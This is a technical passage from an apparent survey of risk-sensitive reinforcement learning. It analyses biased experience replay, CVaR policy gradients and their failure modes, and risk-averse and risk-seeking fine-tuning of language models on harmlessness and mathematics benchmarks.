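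The next experiments used MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. During training, each positive reward dropped by 30 with probability 0.02 and otherwise rose by about 0.61, which left its mean unchanged. Tests used the original rewards. Because the same screen may never appear twice, SAMPLE grouped screens using a separate network that compresses each image into a short code.

| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | SAMPLE |
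|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

The equivalent loss suggests why scores collapsed in four games. With these penalties, a reward that averages 1 is worth about −0.04 to a prioritized learner at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the settings at the start of training, so scoring a point looks slightly worse than doing nothing. However, the calculation ignores the effects of neural networks, and scores did not collapse in Breakout. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof chose learning rates on the unaltered games and did not try full correction from the start in MinAtar, so better tuning might recover some of the lost score.

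Even b = 1 may not fully correct the bias in practice, because most implementations divide the importance weights by the largest weight in the batch to keep steps small. In a batch of one, this division removes the correction entirely, just as normalizing removes the tilt from a tilted loss.

Changing the priorities can also avoid chasing noise. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) argues that TD errors mix what the learner could still learn with randomness it can never predict, and bases priorities on estimates of uncertainty instead. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) uses a prediction of the average TD error for each state and action. All outcomes of an action then have the same priority, so only between-group reweighting remains. On a 50-state chain with skewed noise in the final reward, this variant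 did better than plain prioritization without correction. But none of the prioritized methods tested in that paper consistently beat uniform replay at choosing actions, so the case for prioritizing is weaker than the Atari scores suggest.

### Replaying bad outcomes on purpose

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, use within-group reweighting deliberately. At each step, with probability m, their Q-learner updates its values from a stored transition drawn according to chosen replay weights. Otherwise it takes a real step, updates from the new transition and stores it. They don't correct for the resulting bias, because it is meant to make the learner cautious.

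They give a theorem for any replay weights that converge over time. The learning rates must shrink in the usual way, and the learner must keep trying every action while increasingly choosing the best one. They conclude that the values then converge with probability 1 to the optimal values of an altered environment, whose outcome probabilities mix real and replayed experience. They prove this by treating each set of replay weights as a rule for updating the whole table of values. Applying a rule to any two tables shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was, so each rule has a single fixed point, and these fixed points converge as the weights do.

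The learner is therefore still maximizing an expected value, but under different probabilities. If outcome o of some action has true probability q(o) and replay probability w(o), its altered probability should be

[(1 − m) · d · q(o) + m · w(o)] / [(1 − m) · d + m · W]

Here W is the total replay probability of the action in that state, and d is the fraction of real steps on which the learner takes that action in that state. Szlak and Shamir's formula has 1 in place of d. Their proof should use the probability that a real step involves this state and action, but instead uses the sum of the outcome probabilities, which is always 1.

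The error matters in any environment with many states, where d is small and replay has much more influence than the formula implies. It also matters when a learner stops choosing an action, because real experience of the action becomes rare while replay continues, and the action's value drifts toward the average of the replayed outcomes alone. The proof as written therefore does not establish the stated limit.

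Their proposed replay weights multiply three factors:

- the action's share of the total reward variance, summed over every action in every state
- exp(−βr) for reward r, divided by the sum of the same expression over the distinct rewards seen for that action
- an equal split among the distinct next states seen with that reward

In the test gamble, Safe has no variance, so every replay goes to Risky. With their settings of m = 0.5 and β = 5, the −10 has e^70 times the weight of the 4, so the learner replays almost nothing else. With d = 1, as in their formula, Risky's estimate is the average of its mean and its worst payoff, or −3.35, so the learner takes Safe. By their second theorem, the learner in a one-step problem like this switches to the safe action when the risky action's mean exceeds the safe action's by less than m times the distance from the risky mean to the worst risky payoff.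 Risky's mean is 1.3 above Safe's and 13.3 above its own worst payoff, so replaying on about a tenth of all steps is enough to cause the switch.

For this gamble, the result is close to a recognized risk measure. A blend of the mean and the worst payoff is the limit of the mean–CVaR blend as α approaches zero. Unlike prioritized replay, it does not give extra weight to unusually high payoffs, and it values the OutlierBandit gamble at 0.5.

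The resemblance ends when the probabilities change. The replay weights depend on which distinct rewards have occurred, regardless of how often, so a single −10 gets as much replay as a thousand of them. If the probability of −10 falls from 5% to one in a million, Risky's mean rises to almost 4, but once the learner has seen a −10, its estimate for Risky is −3.00, barely above the earlier −3.35. The learner still refuses Risky, even though it is better than Safe on all but one play in a million.

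The learner's caution about Risky also depends on unrelated actions. Suppose an action in another state gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Its variance is 9,600 and Risky's is 9.31, so Risky now gets about 0.1% of the replays. Risky's estimated value returns to 3.29 and the learner chooses it, although neither Risky nor Safe has changed.

The variance factor can even lower an action's estimate when its payoffs improve. If the variances of all other actions add up to 93.1, Risky's estimate is 2.19 and the learner chooses Risky. If one play in a hundred then pays 34 instead of 4, the mean rises to 3.6, but the variance doubles, so the learner replays the −10 more often. The estimate drops to 1.66 and the learner switches to Safe. Exponential weights on payoffs can also penalize improvements, but here the cause is the variance share.

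Szlak and Shamir tested the scheme in two small grid worlds. In one, a 4 × 5 grid, some moves give a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, ordinary moves give −1, and reaching the goal gives 150. Ordinary Q-learning took the direct route, which included the volatile moves, while the learner with biased replay took a detour to avoid them.

This outcome is easier to explain when the formula includes the visit frequency d. If five moves are equally volatile, each receives a fifth of the replays. With d = 1, the average immediate reward of such a move would be 0, which is still better than the −1 of an ordinary move. If each volatile move accounts for only one real step in eighty, the average is about −93, so avoiding the move makes sense. The number of volatile moves would therefore affect how cautious the learner is about each one.

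The other grid has a cliff along one side. The reward is −12 for a fall, −1 for each ordinary step, and +10 for reaching the goal. One action in ten sends the agent in a random direction. The Q-learning agent walked along the edge, while the agent with biased replay kept farther away.

Szlak and Shamir compared their scheme with Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule of unequal steps for positive and negative errors. That rule found a safe route in the first grid but not in the second, where they tried values of κ between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The learner either walked along the cliff edge or jumped off at once. A method that assumes the worst possible transitions succeeded at the cliff but not in the first grid, where only the rewards are random. The tests show that biased replay can produce cautious routes where these two methods do not. But Szlak and Shamir show only the final routes, without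 accident rates or average returns, so it is unclear how much safety the learner gained or how much return it gave up.

### Replaying risky transitions less

A recent robotics method appears to do the reverse. Jung, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Prioritized Experience Replay for Stable In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot hand to rotate a block or an egg. Their method, Risk-PER, gives each transition a risk score ζ. It adds 0.1 if the object reaches the side of the palm, 0.2 if it turns about the wrong axis and 0.1 if it drops. The sampling weight is

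exp(−log₁₀ ζ)

which falls as the risk score rises. A score of 0.1 gives a weight of 2.72, and the maximum score of 0.4 gives 1.49. For transitions with no risk, the formula replaces zero with a small constant whose value Jung and colleagues do not report. If it were 0.001, the learner would draw a safe transition about seven times as often as one with a drop.

Jung and colleagues explain their formula inconsistently. Their abstract describes a bias toward lower-risk experiences, which matches the formula, but a later passage says that giving a risk factor a larger weight makes the learner replay transitions with that risk more often. Under the formula, a larger weight makes the learner replay them less often. The formula also makes the learner replay drops more often than wrong rotations, although they call dropping the most critical risk.

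Suppose Risky's −10 outcome had a risk score of 0.1 and its 4 outcome had a score of 0. With the constant at 0.001 and no importance correction, the −10 would count about 0.14 times as much as the 4, and Risky's estimate would rise from 3.3 to 3.90. Applied to different outcomes of the same action, this weighting makes a learner more willing to take risks.

Jung and colleagues nevertheless found that the robot hand performed better and had fewer risky events with Risk-PER than with hindsight experience replay (HER), which also learns from failed attempts by treating the results they achieved as goals. Success on the block rose from 57% with HER to 89% with Risk-PER, and on the egg from 3% to 78%. The average rate of the three risky events fell from 22% to 7% for the block and from 41% to 16% for the egg.

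Success rose as risk fell, so these results do not show risk aversion in the sense of giving up expected payoff for safety. The reward was 0 at the goal and −1 otherwise, with no separate penalty for a drop, so a more skillful policy would improve both measures. The improvement may have come from training more on states in which the learner held the object securely, which is partly a between-group effect. The experiments do not separate this from a change in outcome frequencies.

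The evidence is also limited to three training runs per method, all in simulation. The significance test for success is consistent with treating the 150 trials per method as independent, but those trials come from only three trained policies. Two methods that penalized risk in the reward almost eliminated risky events with the block, but succeeded in only about 3% of trials. Jung and colleagues did not tune these penalties thoroughly, so the comparison is weak evidence that handling risk through replay works better than handling it through the reward.

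*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead keeps unsafe transitions in a separate buffer, so that the learner keeps replaying them after accidents become rare. The replayed failures train a network that predicts the probability of staying safe over the next several steps. This keeps the network from forgetting past dangers, but the proportion of failures in the training data also affects its predictions. If failures follow 1% of visits to a state but make up half of the training examples from it, a network trained without correcting for this will estimate the risk there at 50%.

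## Training a policy on its worst episodes

Many systems, including most that train language models by reinforcement learning, adjust the policy directly by making actions more or less likely according to how well the episodes containing them turned out. A trainer who uses only the worst episodes can maximize CVaR this way, but each update must subtract the right threshold from the returns, and even a correct update can fail to improve the policy.

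### From returns to policy updates

Let P_θ(τ) be the probability of an episode τ under a policy with parameters θ, and let R be the episode's return. Changing θ changes how likely each episode is but not its return. Because the derivative of P is P times the derivative of log P, the gradient of the mean return is

∇E[R] = E[R · S], where S = ∇ log P_θ(τ)

The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of S, which is called the score. The score is therefore the sum of ∇ log π_θ(a|s) over the steps of the episode, where π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction of the score makes the episode's actions more likely. A learner can run a batch of episodes, multiply each episode's score by its return and average the results, without a model of the environment.

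Scores average to zero over all episodes because the episodes' probabilities always sum to one. The learner can therefore subtract any constant, called a baseline, from the returns without changing the average update. The baseline is usually the average return, so each update makes better-than-average episodes more likely and worse ones less likely.

Suppose the policy in the test gamble chooses Risky with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score is 1 − p after Risky and −p after Safe. The gradient of the mean is 1.3 × p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so an ordinary learner ends up always choosing Risky.

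### The CVaR gradient

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the corresponding update for CVaR. With the threshold t fixed, the expression t − (1/α) E[max(0, t − R)] contains only an ordinary expectation, so the policy gradient applies to it. As before, we can treat the best threshold, the α-quantile ν, as a constant:

∇CVaR_α = E[(R − ν) · S | R ≤ ν]

Tamar and colleagues derived this result for continuous returns by differentiating the condition that the tail always contains probability α. Each episode in the tail has weight R − ν, its return minus the threshold, which is zero or negative. The update therefore makes these episodes less likely, in proportion to how far their returns fall below the threshold, and episodes above the threshold don't contribute to it.

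At p = 0.5, the policy receives −10 with probability 0.025, 2 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.475. For α = 0.1 the threshold is 2, so only the −10 has a nonzero weight, which is −10 − 2 = −12. The gradient with respect to θ is (1/0.1) × 0.025 × (−12) × 0.5 = −1.5, which moves the policy toward Safe.

In practice, the learner sorts a batch of N returns and uses the one at position αN from the bottom as its threshold. Tamar and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is at most of order 1/√N, and that training converges to a local optimum of CVaR if the batches keep growing, even very slowly.

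One test of the method used Tetris. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so waiting for a large clearance could earn more but was risky. At α = 0.05, with 1,000 games per update, the CVaR-trained controller had a lower average score but a higher CVaR than one trained to maximize the average. It was less likely to build deep wells, narrow gaps that can earn many points when filled but raise the stack.

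A second test used α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, so only about two games per batch fell in the tail. Sampling from a modified simulator and correcting for the change made training converge more than twice as fast. The controllers in both tests used only the current board as input. Because whole-episode CVaR is time-inconsistent, the best policy for it may also have to depend on the points already scored.

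### Why the threshold matters

A trainer might instead keep the worst episodes and run the ordinary update on them, on the assumption that the baseline makes no difference. But scores average to zero over all episodes, not over the tail. If the trainer subtracts b instead of ν, the average update is wrong by

(ν − b) · E[S | R ≤ ν]

The second factor is 1/α times the rate at which a change in the policy moves episodes across the threshold. Episodes that enter or leave the tail should have no first-order effect, and only a baseline of ν ensures this, because it gives an episode at the threshold zero weight.

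The next table shows what happens at p = 0.5 and α = 0.1 when every payoff in the test gamble rises or falls by 20. Such a shift should not affect the choice.

| Payoffs | Correct gradient | Gradient with no baseline |
|---|---|---|
| −10, 2, 4 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 10, 22, 24 | −1.5 | −7 |
| −30, −18, −16 | −1.5 | +3 |

In the last row, the update without a baseline moves the policy toward Risky because most of the tail consists of Safe plays with a return of −18. The update penalizes these plays because their returns are negative.

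Positive payoffs can cause the opposite mistake. Tamar and colleagues consider a policy whose return has a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, at α = 0.5. The correct gradient is 1, since raising θ raises CVaR equally. Without the baseline, the gradient is 1 − 0.80θ, so the update lowers θ for any mean above about 1.25. The worst half of the episodes then have mostly positive payoffs, so the update reinforces them. (Their appendix has a sign error that places the reversal at means below −1.25.) Subtracting the average return of the selected episodes, as a standard update would, gives 0.36, which has the right sign but is much too small.

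### Rank weights as a changing utility function

Other distortion risk measures have a similar gradient. Suppose a small change in the policy changes the cumulative distribution of returns at x by δF(x). A measure with rank weights w then changes by −∫ w(F(x)) δF(x) dx. Integration by parts shows that an expected utility E[U(R)] changes by −∫ U′(x) δF(x) dx. The two changes are equal if

U′(x) = w(F(x))

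The gradient is therefore E[U(R) · S], an ordinary policy gradient with U(R) in place of R. Economists call U a local utility function because it describes the objective only near the current policy. For the mean, U has slope 1 everywhere. For CVaR, its slope is 1/α below the threshold and zero above it, which reproduces the weights R − ν. When w never increases from the worst rank to the best, U is concave, so each step is one a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would take.

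The correct multiplier for the score is U, the integral of the rank weights, not the return times its rank weight. For example, training on the worse of two draws gives w(u) = 2(1 − u). If returns are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the correct multiplier for a return x is 2x − x², which increases up to x = 1. The return times its weight is 2x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.5 and gives a return of 1 the same multiplier as a return of 0.

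U changes with the policy, which can trap a learner. At α = 0.1, the threshold is 2 when p is below about 0.947. Risky then falls short of it by 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 on average and Safe never falls short, so the policy moves toward Safe. When p is above 0.947, the threshold is 4. Safe then falls short by 2 on every play and Risky by only 0.7 on average, so the policy moves toward Risky.

As the probability p of gambling rises from 0, CVaR falls from 2 to −3.68 at p = 0.947, then climbs to −3 at p = 1. A learner that starts with p above 0.947 will therefore end up always gambling, even with an exact gradient, although always choosing Safe would give a CVaR 5 points higher.

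The same shape appears whenever a policy mixes two gambles. Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression is linear in the mixing probability for any fixed threshold, so its maximum over thresholds is convex. The best mixture therefore always puts all the probability on one gamble, but following the gradient may lead to the wrong one.

### Blindness to success

At smaller α, the gradient can be zero. At α = 0.01, a policy that chooses Risky more than 20% of the time gets −10 on more than 1% of its plays. The threshold is then −10, so every episode in the tail has a weight of zero. CVaR is −10 whether the policy chooses Risky 30% or 90% of the time, and the update leaves the policy unchanged.

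Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues analyzed this problem in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They say a policy has a β-tail barrier if its worst fraction β of episodes all have the same return. When β exceeds α, the CVaR gradient is zero. The learner discards better episodes even if they appear in every batch, which they call blindness to success.

Their example is the Guarded Maze, where an agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short route passes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes a number of points drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. Even after this average loss of 6.4 points per episode, the short route has the highest mean return. But at α = 0.05, its worst episodes are the quarter of guarded episodes with the largest losses to the guard, which average about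 76 points. A longer route avoids the guard, and an agent that completes it scores at least −16.

An agent that wanders without reaching either the guard or the target scores −32. This is better than the CVaR of the short route, so CVaR training can reward the agent for wandering. Greenberg and colleagues found that up to 90% of episodes could end this way during training with Tamar and colleagues' method. At other times the agent took the long route in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%, and the agent never learned the long route.

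Greenberg and colleagues prove that, with N episodes per batch, the probability of escaping a β-tail barrier within n training steps is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

The policy can escape only after a batch in which less than a fraction α of the episodes come from the flat part of the distribution. Until then, the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the probability of drawing such a batch doesn't change. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability of escape within a million steps is below 10⁻⁷. Larger batches lower this bound because they estimate the threshold more accurately.

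The bound is informative only when the barrier is much wider than α. In the test gamble at p = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the barrier is 0.025 wide. About 1% of batches of 400 contain three or fewer payoffs of −10, and these batches push the policy toward Safe, so the learner is slow there but not permanently stuck.

Tamar and colleagues' proofs assume that returns are continuous, which rules out such barriers. For discrete rewards they suggest adding a little smooth noise, and they had no trouble with Tetris, where scores are discrete. On a flat tail, though, the noise would produce a gradient only about as large as the noise itself.

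### Hard conditions and a gradual α

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a schedule that begins with the mean and gradually approaches the intended CVaR. At step m of M, the learner uses

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(0.8M))

so it reaches the target α after 80% of training. Early on, good episodes contribute to the updates, and the policy can learn from them before the focus narrows.

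The second part is a sampler that chooses difficult conditions more often, such as a high chance of a guard or a large average payment. After each batch, it uses the cross-entropy method to refit the distribution of conditions to those that produced the lowest returns. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the difficult conditions change as the policy improves. The learner multiplies each update by an importance weight to correct for the change in how often its condition is sampled. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the sampler drew episodes exactly from the tail, with an accurate threshold, the variance of the CVaR gradient would fall to at most α times what it was. This would make up for the data that CVaR training normally discards.

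"Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" compares CeSoR with an ordinary policy gradient and with Tamar and colleagues' standard CVaR method on three tasks. In the Guarded Maze, only CeSoR learned the long route. The policy trained with CeSoR's sampler alone failed to learn from successful episodes, as the standard CVaR policy did, and the one trained with its schedule alone took the short route.

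In a driving simulation at α = 0.01, a car followed an erratic leader that braked hard on 0.2% of its moves, so hard braking occurred in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's CVaR was 28% better than the baselines'. Its car kept a larger distance from the leader, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that occurred under the policy trained on the mean. The standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than the policy trained on the mean.

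The third task was to allocate computer servers to user requests. CeSoR kept five servers running and added more at peak times, while the standard CVaR method always ran eight. The ordinary policy ran four by default and was slower when demand surged.

Greenberg and colleagues explain that the sampler preserves risk aversion while α′ is still high. With an exact importance correction, this could not be true of the average update, which at α′ = 1 would follow the gradient of the mean whatever conditions the sampler chose. But they limited the correction factors to between 0.2 and 5, so the correction was not exact. If the sampler raised the chance of a guard to 60% and the mean payment to 64, an episode with a payment of 200 should have a factor of about 0.03. The limit raises it to 0.2, nearly seven times the correct value. Some of CeSoR's caution may come from this incomplete correction.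 Less noisy gradients may also have helped the policy respond to the guard before it settled on the short route. The experiments do not separate the two explanations.

CeSoR also requires control over the training conditions. That is easy in a simulator, but someone training a policy in real traffic can choose the time and the road but can't control when another driver brakes.

### Capped returns, quantiles and fitted tails

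More recent methods try to use the discarded episodes without controlling the environment. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025. If q is the α-quantile of the best policy's return, maximizing CVaR is equivalent to maximizing

E[min(R, q)]

The learner now trains on every episode, treating any return above the cap q as q. It can also spread the capped return over the episode by replacing the reward at each step t with min(k_t, q) − min(k_(t−1), q), where k_t is the total reward collected up to step t.

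In the test gamble, capping solves both problems. The best policy always takes Safe, so the cap is 2. The capped value of Risky is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 1.4, and the policy moves toward Safe from any starting point, at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.01. But the learner needs the best policy's quantile before it has found that policy. If it set the cap at 4, the quantile of a policy that always takes Risky, the capped value of Risky would be 3.3 and the learner would keep taking it.

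Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. It maximizes

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α + ω · (average of the β-quantiles for β between 0 and α)

The two terms are equal, so the objective is still CVaR for any ω between 0 and 1. They differ in how the learner can estimate their gradients. A quantile of the total return satisfies a step-by-step equation similar to the one used in Q-learning, so the learner can use every transition it has collected. In tasks where Luo and Delage could verify whether behavior was risk-averse, the combined method improved substantially on the standard CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed other methods.

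The two terms are equal only if the same policy is used at every quantile level. In the test gamble, Safe has the higher quantile at levels up to 0.05 (2 against −10), and Risky has the higher one between 0.05 and 0.1 (4 against 2). A learner that chose between them separately at each level would get an average of 3 at α = 0.1, where no policy has a CVaR above 2. Luo and Delage train a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state.

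For very small α, the main difficulty is a shortage of data. At α = 0.001, even 50,000 episodes contain only 50 in the tail. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, published in October, estimate the far tail from less extreme losses. They choose a loss threshold u, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it, and extrapolate:

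CVaR_α ≈ u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(loss > u)/α

Here σ is the fitted scale and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. The objective is still CVaR if the fitted curve describes the tail correctly, but all losses above u now influence the gradient. An earlier version of the method varied the policy's parameters one at a time to see how the estimate changed, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin instead differentiate the formula directly. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, they use the ordinary CVaR estimate.

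They trained networks to hedge a stock option when the stock price occasionally jumps. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the new method and standard CVaR training performed almost identically, and both had a mean hedging error of −1.31 (a small gain). On 3,000 paths chosen from the 0.1% with the largest option payoffs, the mean error was 17.49 with standard training and 10.03 with the new method, and the largest error was 114 with standard training and 84 with the new method. The new method kept its advantage with training sets from 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

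These figures do not show that CVaR itself fell by a similar amount, because the extreme paths were those with the largest option payoffs, not necessarily those on which a given policy lost most. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods had similar CVaR on validation data after about 20 passes through the training data, though the new method reached that level faster and more steadily.

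### Cautious language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, an episode is usually one response to one prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores it. A trainer can rank responses to the same prompt or results across many prompts, and this choice can reverse the effect of a risk measure.

Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RA-RLHF) in 2024. The method maximizes the CVaR of a response's reward for each prompt, averaged over prompts, after subtracting a penalty for drifting from the original model. This makes it averse to unlucky responses, such as an occasional toxic reply to a harmless question. To estimate the objective, it ranks the sampled responses to each prompt by reward and updates the model on the low-reward tail.

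*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made α an input to the model, so that users can choose after training how cautious it should be. A second network predicts the threshold for each prompt and each α, and training follows the gradient of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The main experiments used a small model, Pythia-70M, with classifiers or a cost model scoring harmfulness, toxicity and the sentiment of film reviews. Training covered α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the table gives the CVaR of the scores at two levels on which the new model was not trained.

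| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Sentiment, α = 0.2 | Sentiment, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

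The single risk-conditioned model performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each level, with about 1% more parameters. Stating the risk level in the prompt of an untrained model raised its harmlessness at α = 0.2 only to 0.98. On harmlessness, training for caution involved little trade-off, since the model trained at α = 0.1 did nearly as well at α = 0.8 as the model trained for that level. The trade-off was larger on sentiment, although those scores varied widely between runs.

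Liu and colleagues also used their gradient to train models, each at a single fixed α. These did better than RA-RLHF in most cases, which suggests that selecting the lowest-scoring responses is less effective than following the CVaR gradient. A missing or incorrect threshold baseline could cause such a difference, but they do not isolate the cause. Because the scores come from imperfect models of human judgment, they also used a language model to judge safety. In most comparisons, it chose the specialist RA-RLHF models slightly more often than the risk-conditioned one.

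### Pass-or-fail rewards

Mathematics and programming tasks often have only two rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the only relevant slope of the local utility function is the one between rewards 0 and 1, which equals w(1 − p). Rank weights applied to one question therefore rescale its update without changing the direction. For CVaR, the scale is 1/α if the failure rate is below α and zero if it is above. At α = 0.1, questions that the model fails more than a tenth of the time would contribute nothing to the update.

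Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, avoid this by grouping questions into bundles of five and ranking the bundles by their total scores. The worst 20% of bundles get a weight of 1 + ω, with ω ≥ 0, the next 60% a weight of 1, and the best 20% no weight. These weights never increase with rank, so the objective is risk-averse. Apart from a constant factor, it is a mixture of CVaR at 0.2 and CVaR at 0.8:

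0.2ω · CVaR₀.₂ + 0.8 · CVaR₀.₈

The update multiplies each score by the matching local utility, whose slope changes at the 20% and 80% quantiles. Running estimates track both quantiles. A bundle may rank low because of unlucky answers or because its questions are hard, so the method also shifts training toward hard questions.

Ren and colleagues compared RiskPO with GRPO, a standard method that scores each response relative to other responses to the same question. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.65% on six hard mathematics benchmarks when trained with RiskPO, 43.87% with DAPO, the next-best method, and 40.41% with GRPO. RiskPO's largest lead over DAPO was 6.7 points, or two problems, on a 30-problem contest.

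On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.25% with bundles of five questions and 65.80% with single questions, compared with 66.55% for GRPO. These averages are consistent with the single-slope result. If between 20% and 80% of individual answers are wrong, the slope is 1 and RiskPO's objective is the ordinary mean.

They also trained a risk-seeking version that favored the highest-scoring bundles. Its entropy, which measures how varied its answers are, dropped sharply. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. They attribute the difference to the risk-seeking version neglecting hard questions.

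### Seeking the best outcomes

Jiang and colleagues, whose bandit experiment with reversed exponential weights showed a learner escaping a mediocre solution, concluded that risk-seeking training increases the variety of answers. Their method, RS-GRPO, works on the responses to each question separately. It replaces the usual advantage, the number that multiplies a response's score, with

(1/β) · (exp(βr) / (average of exp(βr) over the responses) − 1)

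where r is the response's reward and β > 0. The objective is the entropic measure with −β in place of β.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose a policy chooses an action worth 1 with probability 0.01, one worth 0.6 with probability 0.6, and one worth 0 with probability 0.39. An ordinary gradient step on the standard softmax parameters makes the best action less likely, because the second-best action is worth more than average and is so common that raising its probability takes probability from the others. At β = 4, the step makes the best action more likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always has this effect, but that beyond some point a larger β slows progress.

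With pass-or-fail rewards, RS-GRPO also only rescales the update for each question. At β = 2, the scale is about 3.2 for a question the model almost never solves and 0.43 for one it almost always solves. A risk-seeking objective applied within each question therefore gives hard questions more emphasis, as does a risk-averse objective applied to bundles ranked across questions. The risk-seeking version of RiskPO instead emphasized easy questions, which helps explain why the two groups reached opposite conclusions about risk-seeking training.

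Jiang and colleagues measured how often a model's first answer was correct (pass@1) and how often at least one of 32 answers was correct (pass@32), and averaged both rates over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
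| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8% of problems were never solved under GRPO but sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3% showed the reverse. But 3% were always solved under GRPO and only usually solved under RS-GRPO, compared with 1% in the other direction, so RS-GRPO was somewhat less reliable on easy problems. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO improved on GRPO but did not beat the original model when each had hundreds of attempts.

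## Weights on single steps and weights on whole episodes

The same rank-based weights can optimize different objectives depending on whether they are applied to whole episodes or to the outcomes of each step. Weighting whole episodes gives static risk, which applies a risk measure once, to the total payoff. Weighting the outcomes of each step gives nested risk, which applies the measure at every step to the value of what follows. The two agree for a single play of the test gamble but can lead to opposite choices over many plays.

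### One reweighting budget, or a new one at every step

Suppose a Q-learner sorts the targets it has seen for each action in each state and averages only the worst fraction α. Its estimates settle where

Q(s, a) = CVaR_α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The estimates on the right-hand side are themselves tail averages over later steps, so the risk aversion compounds. It also compounds when a learner makes larger updates after negative TD errors, but with expectiles in place of CVaR.

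Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, train a learner of this kind to trade Bitcoin. The learner keeps a tail threshold y for every state–action pair and updates it along with the value estimate. When only the worst fifth of losses counts, the training target for a loss x beyond the threshold is 5x − 4y, so any error in y is multiplied by four in the target. Wu and colleagues reduced the resulting instability by adapting step sizes and sampling during training. On later data, their policy earned 23.6% with a volatility of 9.6%, while holding Bitcoin earned 35.4% with a volatility of 47.9%. The objective was nested CVaR, which differs from the CVaR of the final profit. Trinh and colleagues draw the same distinction for their tree search, whose guarantees apply only to nested CVaR.

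Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) prove in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that static CVaR equals the worst expected total against an adversary who may multiply the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the product of these factors along any episode never exceeds 1/α. At α = 0.1, the product over the whole episode can be at most ten, whereas nested CVaR allows a factor of up to ten at every step.

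### Repeated plays of the test gamble

In ten plays of Risky, the total is 40 minus 14 for every −10. The worst tenth of episodes consists of the 8.6% with two or more −10s, plus enough episodes with one −10 to make up 10%. The average number of −10s in this tenth is about 1.987, so the static CVaR is 40 − 14 × 1.987, or 12.2. In the nested calculation, each play has a value of −3, for a total of −30.

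| Plays | Safe every time | Mean of Risky | Static CVaR of Risky | Nested CVaR of Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 | 20 | 33 | 12.2 | −30 |
| 24 | 48 | 79.2 | 48.8 | −72 |
| 100 | 200 | 330 | 273 | −300 |

Risky's advantage in the mean grows in proportion to the number of plays, while the spread of the total grows only with its square root. If the choice is between Risky every time and Safe every time, a static CVaR maximizer therefore switches to Risky at 24 plays. A nested CVaR maximizer never switches, because its adversary raises the chance of −10 to one half on every play. That makes five −10s in ten plays the expected result, whereas the true chance of five or more is about 1 in 16,000.

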